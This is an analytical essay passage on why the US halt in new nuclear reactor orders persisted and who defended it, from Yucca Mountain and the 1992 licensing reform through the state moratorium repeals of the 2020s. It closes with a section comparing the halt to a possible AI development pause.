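Most of the moratoriums would have loosened or ended if the federal government had solved the waste problem. Congress passed a law in 1982 to find a site for a permanent repository, and in 1987 it told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The state fought the project for the next two decades. The department applied for a license in June 2008, but the Obama administration decided to abandon the site, and Congress provided no money for it after the 2010 budget year. By the end of 2017, about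 79,000 metric tons of used fuel had accumulated, almost all of it at the plants that produced it.

Antinuclear groups opposed Yucca Mountain too, but Nevada was a much stronger opponent. Its governor and lawyers fought the repository, as did Harry Reid, who became majority leader of the US Senate in 2007. Most Nevadans who objected wanted to keep waste out of their state and cared little whether California could build a reactor. By blocking the repository, they kept several other states' moratoriums on new reactors in force.

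The lack of a repository hindered new reactors mainly through state law and by giving opponents an argument that was hard to answer. It didn't directly prevent federal approval. The Natural Resources Defense Council asked the NRC in 1977 to stop licensing reactors until a disposal method existed, but the NRC refused. Utilities could also store used fuel at their plants for decades.

### Public opinion

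Most Americans favored building more reactors in the 1970s, but only a third did by January 1989, according to an Associated Press and Media General poll. Half thought a serious accident was likely. But most still supported running the existing plants, and other polls of the time found that a majority expected nuclear power to play a large part in the country's future, according to a 1989 GAO report.

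In the best-known later series of polls, Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favor nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide the country's electricity. In 1994, 57 percent did. Support fell to 46 percent in 2001, rose to a high of 62 percent in 2010, fell to 44 percent in 2016 and recovered to 49 percent in 2019. These figures are not comparable with the 1989 poll, because someone who wants to keep the old reactors but build no more could say yes to Gallup's question.

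Support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls also didn't rise and fall with reactor orders. It was highest in 2010, when companies were already suspending their projects. It was the same just before the Fukushima accident and a year after it, and reached its lowest point five years after the accident, when energy was cheap. Public opinion probably mattered most in the 1980s, when utility executives listed poor public acceptance alongside cost and risk as reasons not to build. After that it may have made politicians cautious, but it hardly explains when companies decided to build.

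### One license instead of two

While protest was at its lowest, opponents lost much of their ability to demand a second hearing before a finished plant began operating, which had been one of their most useful legal tools. The NRC wanted to settle as many safety questions as possible before construction began. After failing several times to persuade Congress to change the law, it adopted new rules under the existing law in 1989.

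The D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) describes the new process. A manufacturer could get a standard design approved for 15 years, and a company could get a site approved for up to 20. The company then applied for a combined license to build the plant and, with conditions, to run it. The license listed the tests the finished plant had to pass. Once the plant was complete, opponents could get a hearing only if they first presented evidence that it had failed one of these tests. They could petition the NRC to reconsider the license on other grounds, but had no right to a hearing on such petitions.

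The timing mattered because a delay cost a utility most when the plant was ready to run. Engineers and construction workers also used the late hearing to report faults they had seen, as a critic of the change recalled in Common Dreams (2012). The combined license moved nearly all the argument to before construction, when the utility had spent little and workers had no construction faults to report.

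The Nuclear Information and Resource Service led a lawsuit against the rule. In November 1990 three judges upheld the combined license but struck down the limits on late hearings. The full court reheard the case and in 1992 ruled for the NRC on both points. Three of the ten judges thought opponents should still get a hearing on significant new safety information.

The opponents were also losing in Congress. In February 1992, Senators Bob Graham and Wyche Fowler proposed a compromise that would have kept hearings on important safety issues that nobody had considered before construction. The Senate killed it by 52 votes to 43 (League of Conservation Voters, *Public Hearing for Nuclear Reactors*, 1992). A House committee had written a similar protection into its own bill, but in May the full House voted 254 to 160 to weaken it (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Safety*, 1992). In October,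 President George H. W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act, which put the one-step process into law.

A larger movement might have changed the result in the Senate, where five switched votes would have saved the compromise, though the House margin was much wider. But the licensing change brought no orders. The NRC received its first application for a combined license in July 2007, 15 years after the law passed and 18 years after the original rule.

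The combined license's failure to attract orders is some evidence against the view that regulation alone kept reactors away. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, argues that increasingly strict and changeable safety rules made reactors so expensive that the United States had "almost a de facto moratorium". Heninger's evidence is that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and that South Korea builds them for about a quarter of the US cost. The lack of orders doesn't refute this argument, because the combined license changed the licensing procedure but left most of the safety standards in place.

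However, Heninger estimates that with better regulation, nuclear electricity could have cost about $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, but about the same as gas. So after 2009, even a country with much lighter rules would have had little financial reason to prefer a reactor to a gas plant, unless it also put a price on carbon emissions.

### The revival of the 2000s

In the early 2000s, gas prices rose, and many executives expected Congress to limit carbon emissions. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then gave new reactors several subsidies. The first companies to build could claim a tax credit of up to $125 million a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity, for eight years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy* explains. That came to as much as $1 billion for a large reactor, which the industry then said would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. The government would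 also insure companies against regulatory delays and could guarantee loans for up to 80 percent of a project's cost, which meant taxpayers would repay the lenders if the project failed.

Companies responded quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* lists 18 applications for 28 reactors from 2007 to 2009.

| Outcome by 2020 | Applications | Reactors |
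|---|---|---|
| License issued, construction continuing | 1 | 2 |
| License issued, construction abandoned | 1 | 2 |
| License issued, construction never begun | 6 | 10 |
| Application suspended | 2 | 4 |
| Application withdrawn | 8 | 10 |

The NRC refused none of the 18 applications. Companies obtained licenses for 14 reactors but started building only four, which suggests that most of them changed their minds for reasons other than being refused a license.

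Those reasons emerged soon after the applications. The recession that began in late 2007 reduced demand for electricity. Drilling companies were learning to extract gas from shale, and the average price of gas fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. Estimates of reactor costs kept rising, and the bill to limit carbon emissions failed in the Senate in 2010. At gas prices in the following years, the tax credit would have covered only about a third of the $350 million annual cost gap between a reactor and a gas plant.

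Slow licensing may have contributed. The NRC took almost four years to license the Vogtle reactors and almost nine to license two at Turkey Point in Florida, and companies that might have started building in 2008 had time to see gas prices collapse. But some had given up before even a fast review could have finished. Exelon dropped its license application for two reactors in Texas in June 2009, nine months after filing it.

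The revival was therefore already failing when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. The accident did end at least one project early. In April 2011, NRG Energy stopped investing in two planned reactors at the South Texas plant, which the utility that owned Fukushima had also planned to invest in. The NRC set up a task force after the accident. In February 2012 it licensed the Vogtle reactors over the objection of its chairman, who wanted the license to require the plant to apply the lessons of Fukushima. The NRC issued its first new requirements based on the accident a month later. The United States closed no reactors in response to the accident and went on building new ones, while Germany closed eight.

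### Campaigns against loan guarantees

The revival gave the movement's remaining organizations a national cause, and they concentrated on opposing its financing. In 2007 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico added a sentence to an energy bill that would have greatly expanded the loan guarantees. The industry hoped for $25 billion in 2008 and the same amount in 2009. After the New York Times reported this in July, Bonnie Raitt, Jackson Browne and Graham Nash, who had organized the 1979 concerts, started a website and made a music video. In October they and nine national groups delivered 120,000 signatures to Congress, as Harvey Wasserman, another MUSE founder, recounted in Common Dreams (2008).

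Congressional leaders took the provision out of the energy bill. Wasserman called the removal a historic victory for grassroots activism, but a partial one, because a spending law passed that December still allowed $18.5 billion in guarantees for reactors.

The next fight was over President Obama's stimulus bill. In early 2009 a Senate committee added $50 billion in guarantees that could go to reactors and coal plants. Twenty national groups wrote to senators on February 2. Two days later the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2009) sent a letter from 243 organizations and small businesses. Some were very small, such as a porcelain maker in Massachusetts, but others were old opponents such as C-10, Public Citizen and a Long Island group that still used the SHAD name.

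The industry's supporters also campaigned. The American Nuclear Society's *Stimulus Bill update* told members that an "unprecedented campaign" had "flooded the House and Senate with support for nuclear power". House and Senate negotiators still removed the guarantees that month.

Opponents of the guarantees often cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that half of such loans might default, an argument that also appealed to people who had no objection to reactors. Their allies included the libertarian Cato Institute in 2007, and the National Taxpayers Union and Taxpayers for Common Sense in 2010, according to Beyond Nuclear. Negotiators were also trying to shrink the stimulus bill, so the provision might have disappeared anyway.

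The missing $50 billion probably wouldn't have produced many reactors. The government didn't manage to lend all of the $18.5 billion it already had. It offered $8.33 billion for Vogtle in February 2010, four months after Friends of the Earth and other groups asked it to stop because the NRC had found problems with the reactor's design. In October 2010 the company behind a planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs rejected the terms of its guarantee, and talks ended. Cheaper guarantees might have kept a few more projects going longer, but they wouldn't have made the electricity competitive with gas.

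### State laws and who pays in advance

Opponents had more success in the states. In 2009 supporters of nuclear power tried to repeal or loosen moratoriums in six states and failed in all of them, according to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2009). The closest vote was in Minnesota, where the House voted 70 to 62 to keep the ban, with support from the Sierra Club's state chapter, Clean Water Action and several other groups. The service reported another eight defeats for the industry in 2010, but this count comes from an opponent's press release and includes a vote to close an old Vermont reactor (Nuclear Information and Resource Service, 2010).

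These victories probably prevented few reactors. The American Nuclear Society's magazine pointed out in 2009 that no power company planned to build reactors in Kentucky or West Virginia. Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017, but no utility in either state had ordered a reactor by 2020.

According to the magazine, state laws on whether a utility could charge customers for a reactor during construction mattered much more. Charging early spares the utility from borrowing to pay years of interest, and it moves much of the risk to customers. Georgia's legislature allowed it in 2009, which let Georgia Power collect about $2 billion for the Vogtle reactors before they produced any electricity.

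Missouri banned the practice in 1976, when voters approved a measure that consumer and antinuclear activists put on the ballot. In 2009 the utility AmerenUE asked the legislature to lift the ban so that it could build a second reactor at its Callaway plant. Groups representing consumers, the elderly, the poor and industrial companies objected, and the bill did not pass. AmerenUE then suspended the project.

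This is the strongest evidence that the halt needed defenders. A law from the movement's early years could still block a reactor three decades later, but only because people defended it. Most of them wanted to keep their electricity bills down, and some, such as the industrial customers, would probably not have joined an anti-nuclear group like the Clamshell Alliance. Callaway might well have failed later anyway, as similar projects did in states friendlier to the industry.

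### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

Only two of the projects reached full construction, and both belonged to utilities that could charge their customers for a plant before it was finished. The NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle, near Augusta, Georgia, on February 10, 2012, and two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina on March 30. All four were AP1000s, a standard Westinghouse design that was supposed to avoid the custom building and late changes of the 1970s.

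Both projects went wrong anyway. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when work began, factories delivered faulty or late components, and few workers or managers had ever built a reactor. Westinghouse had promised fixed prices for much of the work, and its losses drove it into bankruptcy in March 2017. On July 31 the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned both reactors after spending about $9 billion, and customers continued to pay for the reactors on their bills.

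Georgia's regulators let Vogtle continue, and the federal government increased its loan guarantees to about $12 billion. Georgia Power had expected to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The first began commercial service in July 2023 and the second in April 2024. The project cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion.

Opponents contested both the Vogtle and V.C. Summer projects, but the builders caused most of the delays. The projects are a much better test of whether opposition drives up costs than the reactors of the 1970s, because the combined license had removed most late hearings and there were no mass occupations. The reactors still cost more than twice what their owners had planned. Investors took these new losses just as memories of the earlier ones were fading.

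### Whether the halt needed defenders

Utilities' lack of interest in ordering reactors, rather than activism, kept orders from returning for most of the four decades. Between 1980 and about 2005, the antinuclear movement faced hardly any attempts to end the halt. Even after it lost its fight over licensing in 1992, no orders followed for 15 years. If every antinuclear organization had closed in 1985, utilities would probably still have ordered no reactors in the 1990s.

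Economic conditions had kept reactor orders from returning for a quarter of a century, but they could change faster than a movement could rebuild. The first application for a new reactor came two years after the 2005 subsidy law, and by 2009 companies had proposed 28 reactors. Opponents had a handful of small organizations, the support of some famous musicians and a long list of email addresses. They limited the subsidies and helped to defend several state laws, but they could not stop the Vogtle or V.C. Summer projects.

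Cheap gas did far more to end the revival. If gas prices had stayed at their 2008 level and Congress had put a price on carbon, many more of the 28 reactors might have gone ahead, and the opponents' victories over loan guarantees and advance payments would have mattered much more. Opponents might also have drawn larger crowds if construction had started at a dozen sites. The opponents of the 2000s never faced an industry that had money and customers, so we don't know whether they could have stopped one.

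## Who defended the halt when governments moved to end it in the 2020s?

In the 2020s the nuclear industry finally found customers in technology companies, which wanted huge amounts of electricity for data centers. Electricity demand was rising after years of little growth, and politicians of both parties began removing rules that discouraged new reactors. Most opponents of these changes belonged to small antinuclear groups, with help from some environmental organizations and a few legislators. They lost in six states and in Congress, and in New Jersey no legislator voted with them. In Massachusetts they were still fighting to save a 1982 law at the end of 2026.

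### Repeals in the states

Fifteen states had restrictions on new reactors in 2006. By April 2026, six of them had fully repealed their restrictions, and several others had loosened theirs or were considering doing so. The table draws on Kaufman's *States are lifting bans on nuclear power* and Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026). It shows each state's position as of April 2026, except for Massachusetts.

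| State | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Full repeal, 2016 |
| Kentucky | Full repeal, 2017 |
| Montana | Full repeal, 2021 |
| West Virginia | Full repeal, 2022 |
| Illinois | Exception for small reactors, 2023; full repeal, January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Exception for small reactors, 2025; full repeal, April 2026 |
| Connecticut | Looser rules for small reactors |
| Rhode Island | Still in force, but utilities may buy nuclear electricity from neighboring states |
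| Massachusetts | Still in force; repeal before a conference committee in September 2026 |
| California, Minnesota, Vermont | Still in force; repeal bills under consideration in 2026 |
| Oregon | Still in force; bill for a feasibility study under consideration in 2026 |
| Hawaii | Still in force; a state study advised keeping it |
| Maine | Still in force |

Wisconsin's legislators wanted reliable, low-carbon power for the state's manufacturers, and Kentucky's wanted a power source that could reuse the sites and transmission lines of old coal plants. Montana's legislature repealed a measure that voters had approved in 1978, the movement's first win at the ballot box. These early repeals weren't about any particular plant, which must have made them hard to organize against.

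Illinois took three attempts to fully repeal its moratorium on new reactors. In August 2023 Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, vetoed a repeal because it might allow large reactors "so costly to build that they will cause exorbitant ratepayer-funded bailouts", according to the American Nuclear Society's *illinois lawmakers pass new bill to lift states nuclear ban*. His objection resembled those of ratepayer activists in the 1970s. That fall, legislators proposed a bill limited to reactors of 300 megawatts or less, and the Senate passed it by 44 votes to 7. On October 30, 2025, they passed a full repeal, by 37 to 22 in the Senate and 70 to 37 in the House. Pritzker signed it on January 8, 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026).

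More senators voted no in 2025 than in 2023, but probably not because they had turned against reactors. According to Capitol News Illinois, the repeal was part of a large energy law that also paid for battery storage and gave regulators more authority over utilities, so senators may have had other reasons to oppose it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1977 to stop licensing reactors, says in *Illinois Serves as a Beacon of Hope for Climate Action* that it and its partners in a state coalition initiated the package, along with Pritzker and legislators. It may not have wanted the nuclear clause, but it accepted the clause to get the rest of the law, as it had accepted one in Illinois in 2016.

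In the American Nuclear Society's *From uncertainty to vitality*, Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican who sponsored the 2023 bill, attributes the full repeal to rising prices, warnings from grid operators, and demand from data centers and factories. Her explanation does not include activism on either side.

New Jersey's old law blocked new reactors until there was a federally approved way to dispose of their waste permanently. The new law, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed on April 8, 2026, lets the state accept safe storage instead. It passed both houses with no votes against it, and the labor unions, the manufacturer Holtec and the company that runs the state's reactors all supported it, according to the law firm Greenbaum Law (2026). Company executives and union leaders stood with Sherrill at the signing, according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*.

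Three months later Sherrill signed the Power NJ Act, which also passed unanimously. It sets up a competition to build at least 1,100 megawatts of nuclear capacity, or about one large reactor. World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026) lists strict terms. Customers will pay nothing until a reactor supplies electricity, and they won't pay for cost overruns. The developer must obtain federal financing, and regulators may approve a project only if it benefits ratepayers overall.

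The legislators had rejected the movement's conclusion but accepted much of its argument about cost. Their conditions may prove almost as strict as the moratorium. In Missouri, a ban on charging customers before a plant operates had already helped stop a second reactor at Callaway. New Jersey also has a competitive electricity market, and according to Kaufman, in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*, nuclear construction stalled in every state that adopted such a market. Federal loans or a contract with a data center company could change this.

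A few officials sought new restrictions instead. In April 2026 Kevin Parker, who chairs the New York Senate's energy committee, planned to propose a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects while Governor Kathy Hochul was raising the state's nuclear target. In September New Mexico's land commissioner banned new leases for uranium mining on state land, citing more than a thousand old uranium sites in the state, according to nuclear-news' *Uranium mining ban enacted for New Mexico lands* (2026). The ban does not directly affect where utilities can build reactors.

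### The fight over the Massachusetts law

The Massachusetts law bars anyone from building a nuclear plant unless voters approve it in a statewide ballot. Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, proposed repealing it in May 2025 in a bill to make energy more affordable. The House passed the repeal, but the Senate didn't. In September 2026 a conference committee of six legislators was working on a compromise, according to a Clamshell Alliance announcement in Amherst Indy's *Safe Energy Groups Oppose New England Governors’ Pro-Nuclear Summit in Lowell* (2026). The committee has until January 2027, according to MAPC's *Senate Energy Affordability Bill Summary* (2026).

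The law's defenders come from small groups, some of which grew out of fights over plants that have since closed. Diane Turco, who directs Cape Downwinders on Cape Cod, told a local radio station that the law "protects the public" and that repealing it would be undemocratic (CAI's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026)). Community Action Works' *take action keep safeguards on new nuclear* asked supporters to write to Michael Barrett, the senator most involved in drafting the Senate's bill. The Clamshell Alliance and the Citizens Awareness Network, another New England group, urged residents to contact conference committee members.

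These are sensible tactics for people without a mass following. A handful of legislators will decide, and they can quietly drop the repeal without voting against nuclear power. The argument also appeals to people who have no objection to reactors but don't want to give up a vote. In 1982 a few people defended California's moratorium in much the same way, by reading a federal waste bill closely. But it is hard to tell how much the letters influenced the Senate, because senators may have had their own reasons for keeping the law.

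### Congress and the president

Resistance in Congress had almost disappeared by 2024, when the Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2. The Act cut licensing fees for new reactor designs and required the NRC to work more efficiently. In 1992, 43 senators had voted to preserve opponents' right to a hearing on new safety issues.

President Donald Trump went further in May 2025, with executive orders that set deadlines for NRC licensing decisions and called for ten large new reactors to be under construction by 2030. In September 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced six more nuclear bills. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan 2026) describes one that would streamline licensing hearings, some of which the NRC must hold even when nobody asks for them, and another that would let the agency's independent safety advisers skip applications that raise no new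 issues. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, used what influence he had to improve the bills rather than stop them. He made his support conditional on amendments to two of them and on more transparency about reactors that the Department of Energy authorizes.

On December 3, 2026 Trump signed a broader law that shortens environmental reviews for many kinds of energy project and narrows the conditions that trigger a full review. Opponents of nuclear power had won such reviews for nuclear plants in the Calvert Cliffs case. Many Democrats objected to weakening the reviews, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). But reactors were only a small part of the dispute.

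### Few firm commitments so far

Governments have done much more to end the halt than companies have. By the fall of 2026 the NRC had approved the construction of at least two commercial power reactors, one in Wyoming in March and one at Clinch River in Tennessee in September. The Tennessee permit was the first for a small modular reactor, a type that produces up to about 300 megawatts and that manufacturers hope to build in factories (Rowe (2026), in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). A permit doesn't commit a company to finishing a reactor. In the last revival, companies obtained licenses for ten reactors that they never began building.

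Developers have also started up microreactors, which are much smaller still. World Nuclear News reported in July 2026 that a fourth one in the United States had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. These reactors test new designs and add almost nothing to the electricity supply.

The announced plans are far larger. Hochul wants five gigawatts of new nuclear capacity in New York by 2040. Michigan's governor supports two small reactors at the Palisades plant, where the owner is also restarting the old reactor. New Jersey's regulators have until July 2028 to approve a project. Opponents in the 2020s have therefore mostly fought laws and plans, and few communities have yet had to decide how they feel about a new reactor nearby.

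### Lobbying in seven states

*Nuking Renewables* (2026), a study by Brown University's Climate and Development Lab, indicates how one-sided the debate in the legislatures was. It draws on lobbying reports and committee testimony on pro-nuclear bills from 2025 in Arizona, Colorado, Illinois, Maryland, Rhode Island, Texas and Wisconsin. Electric and gas utilities, business associations, the nuclear industry, conservative organizations and labor unions formed a broad coalition in favor, and at least one of these groups supported nearly every bill. Together they took 261 positions in support of 28 bills, or about nine per bill, and only 7 positions against 4 bills.

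The 7 opposing positions came from the coalition's own sectors, so the figures of 261 and 7 do not compare all supporters with all opponents. Most of the opposition came from environmental groups, which neither figure includes. These groups argued that reactors were dangerous and that nuclear power would draw attention and investment away from renewable energy. In both figures, a sentence in a lobbying report also counts the same as a day of expert testimony.

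This initial study was done by a small team of graduate students, and only three of its seven states ever had a moratorium, but it still provides useful evidence of who supported the industry. In the 1970s, industrial customers and consumer groups had often fought over the cost of reactors in the same hearings as environmentalists. By 2025, business associations were among the most reliable supporters of pro-nuclear bills, apparently because their members feared an electricity shortage more than an expensive plant.

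### Diablo Canyon stays open

The movement came closest to a late victory at Diablo Canyon, the California plant that protesters had blockaded in 1981. In 2016, Pacific Gas and Electric agreed with labor unions and environmental groups to close both reactors by 2025. State regulators approved the plan, and the company stopped seeking new licenses.

Then a heat wave in August 2020 forced rolling blackouts in California, and officials feared worse shortages once the plant, which supplied nearly a tenth of the state's electricity, closed. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had supported the closure in 2016 as lieutenant governor, asked the legislature in August 2022 to keep the plant open. It agreed within weeks, with only a handful of votes against. The state offered the company a loan of up to $1.4 billion and allowed the reactors to run until 2030. By April 2026, as Kaufman notes, the company had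 federal approval to run them for two more decades.

Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had negotiated the closure, opposed the extension. Friends of the Earth sued the company for breaking the agreement. Mothers for Peace, the local intervener, went to court over the NRC's decision to let the reactors run past their original licenses while it considered new ones. Both groups lost. Nobody blockaded the plant as protesters had in the 1980s, and some local campaigners now wanted it kept open, including two women who worked there and had founded Mothers for Nuclear in 2016 for that purpose.

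The closure had looked secure because it had a signed agreement, the owner's consent and the regulators' approval. But it depended on California having enough electricity without the plant, and once that was in doubt, the legislature reversed it in less than a month.

### The protest at Lowell

On September 30, 2026, Healey hosted a summit on nuclear power for the six New England states at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. *New England states put aside differences to talk nuclear strategy* (Rains, 2026) reported that all six governors favored new reactors. The Clamshell Alliance and six other groups in a Massachusetts coalition called a rally outside. A few days earlier, the columnist Rob Okun had promised in *New England Governors* (2026) that protesters would come "in droves."

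*Clamshell Alliance returns to the barricades* (Detmold, 2026) describes a gathering of about three dozen people from New Hampshire, Vermont and Massachusetts who seemed "a bit dazed by the circularity of time". Some had first met in the 1970s to stop the Seabrook reactors. They held a press conference, and someone towed a mock cask of nuclear waste past the building. The governors had all sent aides, so none of them saw it.

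Detmold wrote for an antinuclear website and had no reason to understate the crowd at Lowell. The legal rally at Seabrook in 1978 drew about 18,000 people, 500 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Lowell rally began at eight on a Wednesday morning and was outside a conference, not at a construction site. The Clamshell Alliance's first action was also small, but it was at a construction site, and the group's members were mostly young. *Nuclear New Hampshire* (Pereira 2026) recounts how Nelia Sargent spent the late 1970s handing out antinuclear leaflets in grocery store lines. Someone who was 30 then is now in their late seventies.

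### The case against new reactors

Cost is the opponents' best argument. The last two large US reactors cost about $35 billion, and small reactors, which are supposed to be cheaper, have no track record yet. The activist Stanley Heller, in an article for the Connecticut news site CT Mirror that Beyond Nuclear International republished, points to NuScale, the first company to get NRC approval for a small modular design. NuScale received about $600 million from the Department of Energy, but estimated costs rose, partners left and its Idaho project collapsed in 2023. Kaufman, who is much friendlier to nuclear power, agrees that cheap mass-produced reactors are still mostly theoretical.

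Microreactors started up in the summer of 2026, so Heller and Okun overstate the case when they suggest that nobody has built anything. But a test reactor can show that a design works without showing that anyone can build it at a competitive price. New Jersey's legislators evidently had similar doubts, since they refused to let customers bear the risk.

The opponents are also right that reactors are slow to build. Okun says new ones take 10 to 15 years, and Heller cites an average of 17 from planning to operation. Vogtle took 15 years from Georgia Power's contract to the first reactor's opening. At that pace, a reactor ordered in 2027 would open around 2042, long after the shortages that worry governors today. Supporters reply that the first reactor in a series is always the slowest, that other countries build faster, and that demand will still be there in the 2040s. They could be right,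 but Vogtle and V.C. Summer were also supposed to benefit from a standard design.

Opponents would rather spend the money on wind, solar and batteries, which companies can build in a year or two. Okun suspects that states would have shown little interest in reactors if the Trump administration hadn't cut nearly $8 billion in funding for renewable energy. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) provides some support for this. Many states are struggling to add enough wind and solar power as federal money dries up, and the political scientist Barry Rabe thinks the billions that Washington is offering for nuclear power help explain the governors' interest. But if federal policy has made renewables harder to build, a governor may reasonably want another source of low-carbon power. The opponents' argument also works better against building new reactors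 than against keeping old ones, since gas plants supplied most of the missing electricity after Indian Point closed.

Opponents' safety arguments now focus on nuclear waste and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Used fuel is stored at about 75 sites around the country, and Heller worries about attacks on the casks, which the United States has never required owners to harden. Sherrill responds that dry storage has had a perfect safety record over four decades. That record supports the safety of storage so far, but the casks have to last until a repository opens, and nobody knows when that will be. Detmold objects that the NRC is dropping its requirement that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

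At Lowell, a physician cited a Harvard study that linked 115,000 cancer deaths since 2000 to living near nuclear plants. The link is statistical, and people who live near reactors may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully account for. The study is weak evidence that reactors cause cancer, but a good reason to study the question more closely.

### Weak, converted or dormant

The halt may have had so few defenders because the opposition to nuclear power was too weak to resist governments, because former opponents had changed their minds, or because people who would object don't do so until a company chooses a site near them.

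No New Jersey legislator voted against the repeal, which suggests that few constituents were asking for a vote against it. The groups that objected had few staff and little money, and they faced utilities, unions and business associations in every legislature. But their weakness alone can't explain a unanimous vote, because groups with little money can usually find a few sympathetic legislators, as the opponents of loan guarantees did in 2009.

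Polls suggest that many people changed their minds. In 2025, 61 percent of Americans told Gallup that they favored nuclear energy, one point below the record and 17 points above the 2016 low. Among Democrats, support rose from 34 to 46 percent over the same period. The Pew Research Center asked instead about building more plants, and in 2025 found 59 percent in favor, including a narrow majority of Democrats. Climate change, high electricity prices and a long period without a serious US accident probably all contributed. The deaths of older opponents probably did too, and these polls can't separate that effect from changes of mind.

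The change among politicians was larger than the change among voters. Gallup found that about half of Democrats still didn't favor nuclear energy in 2025, yet Democratic governors in New York, New Jersey, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts were promoting it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, counted 14 governors who spoke in favor of nuclear energy in their annual addresses in 2026, the most ever. Many voters evidently had doubts too mild to make them call a legislator. Similarly, in 1979 most people who opposed the restart at Three Mile Island did nothing about it.

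Those doubts could grow stronger near a proposed site, as they did at Seabrook when construction was about to start. Greenbaum Law took no side in New Jersey's debate, but it warns developers to expect substantial opposition to actual plants. The state's new law also guarantees a public hearing in any town a company proposes as a site.

The evidence so far only modestly supports this idea. Companies have picked sites in Wyoming and Tennessee, and owners are preparing to restart old reactors at Palisades and even at Three Mile Island, without protests like those of the 1970s. But residents there may be unusually supportive. Developers prefer sites next to existing plants, where many residents work in the industry and know its risks. Kaufman quotes a researcher who thinks New Jersey's next reactor would probably go beside the state's three operating ones, because there is already space for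 it. If companies keep building in such places, protests could remain rare nationwide for a long time even if most other towns would object to a reactor.

Waste sites will likely be a harder test. The Department of Energy wants states to host campuses for making, recycling and storing nuclear fuel, and in July 2026 it named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as the first contenders (Patel 2026, *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE’s Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses*). None of the five ever had a moratorium on reactors. Heller predicts "tumultuous opposition" once their residents realize they might receive used fuel from all over the country. He has been hoping for such a reaction, but Nevada's long fight against Yucca Mountain supports his prediction.

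## Could an AI pause sustain itself as the reactor halt did?

An AI pause could probably sustain itself for a few years, but not for decades as the reactor halt did. Reactors stayed expensive during the halt, but a forbidden AI model would get cheaper to train every year. This is a forecast, because no general AI pause exists. In late 2026 the leading companies were still discussing how to measure one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies compare their models by how well they predict text. Each company would promise not to pass agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that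 teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

### How a pause could begin

An AI pause caused by a slump in investment would most closely resemble the reactor halt. Utilities stopped ordering reactors when demand weakened and money ran short, and AI companies might stop training larger models for the same reasons. Something similar happened on a small scale after GPT-4.5, an unusually large OpenAI model, when companies held off from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls this "a pause, not a halt" and gives two reasons for it: companies needed time to build bigger data centers, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into better performance.

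Utilities that gave up on reactors built gas plants instead, so the country got no new reactors. But when AI companies put off bigger pretraining runs, they found other ways to make models more capable, even though the size of those runs alone might have suggested that AI was stalling. A pause would have to prevent those gains in capability.

A licensing law could stop development without banning it if it required companies to prove that a new model was safe, because nobody knows how to prove this. A liability law might have the same effect if it didn't limit what companies must pay for accidents, since they might find no insurer willing to cover them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes interest in basing AI liability on nuclear law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents but limits what it must pay.

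Governments could also agree on a treaty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself on this, thinks a large coalition could reliably prevent the most dangerous AI development for at least a few years. It would do so mainly by controlling advanced chips, which depend on a handful of suppliers.

After a few quiet years, any of these pauses might look as if it no longer needed defenders.

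### What writers on AI have taken from the reactor halt

Jeffrey Heninger wrote a case study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, as part of a project on technologies that people had good reason to pursue but didn't. He concluded that technological development is not inevitable and that politics can stop it. He also estimated that, with better regulation, the United States could have saved about $16 billion a year, or about 4 percent of what Americans spent on electricity, by generating a fifth of its electricity from reactors instead of coal. The larger losses were indirect, in damage to the climate and thousands of early deaths from air pollution each year.

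Utilities could not have charged for the deaths that reactors would have prevented, and few companies badly wanted to build the reactors that the United States went without. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that it is unclear who could have profited from the technologies in the project, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies expect to collect much more of the value of their products, so a pause would require them to give up something they are eager to sell.

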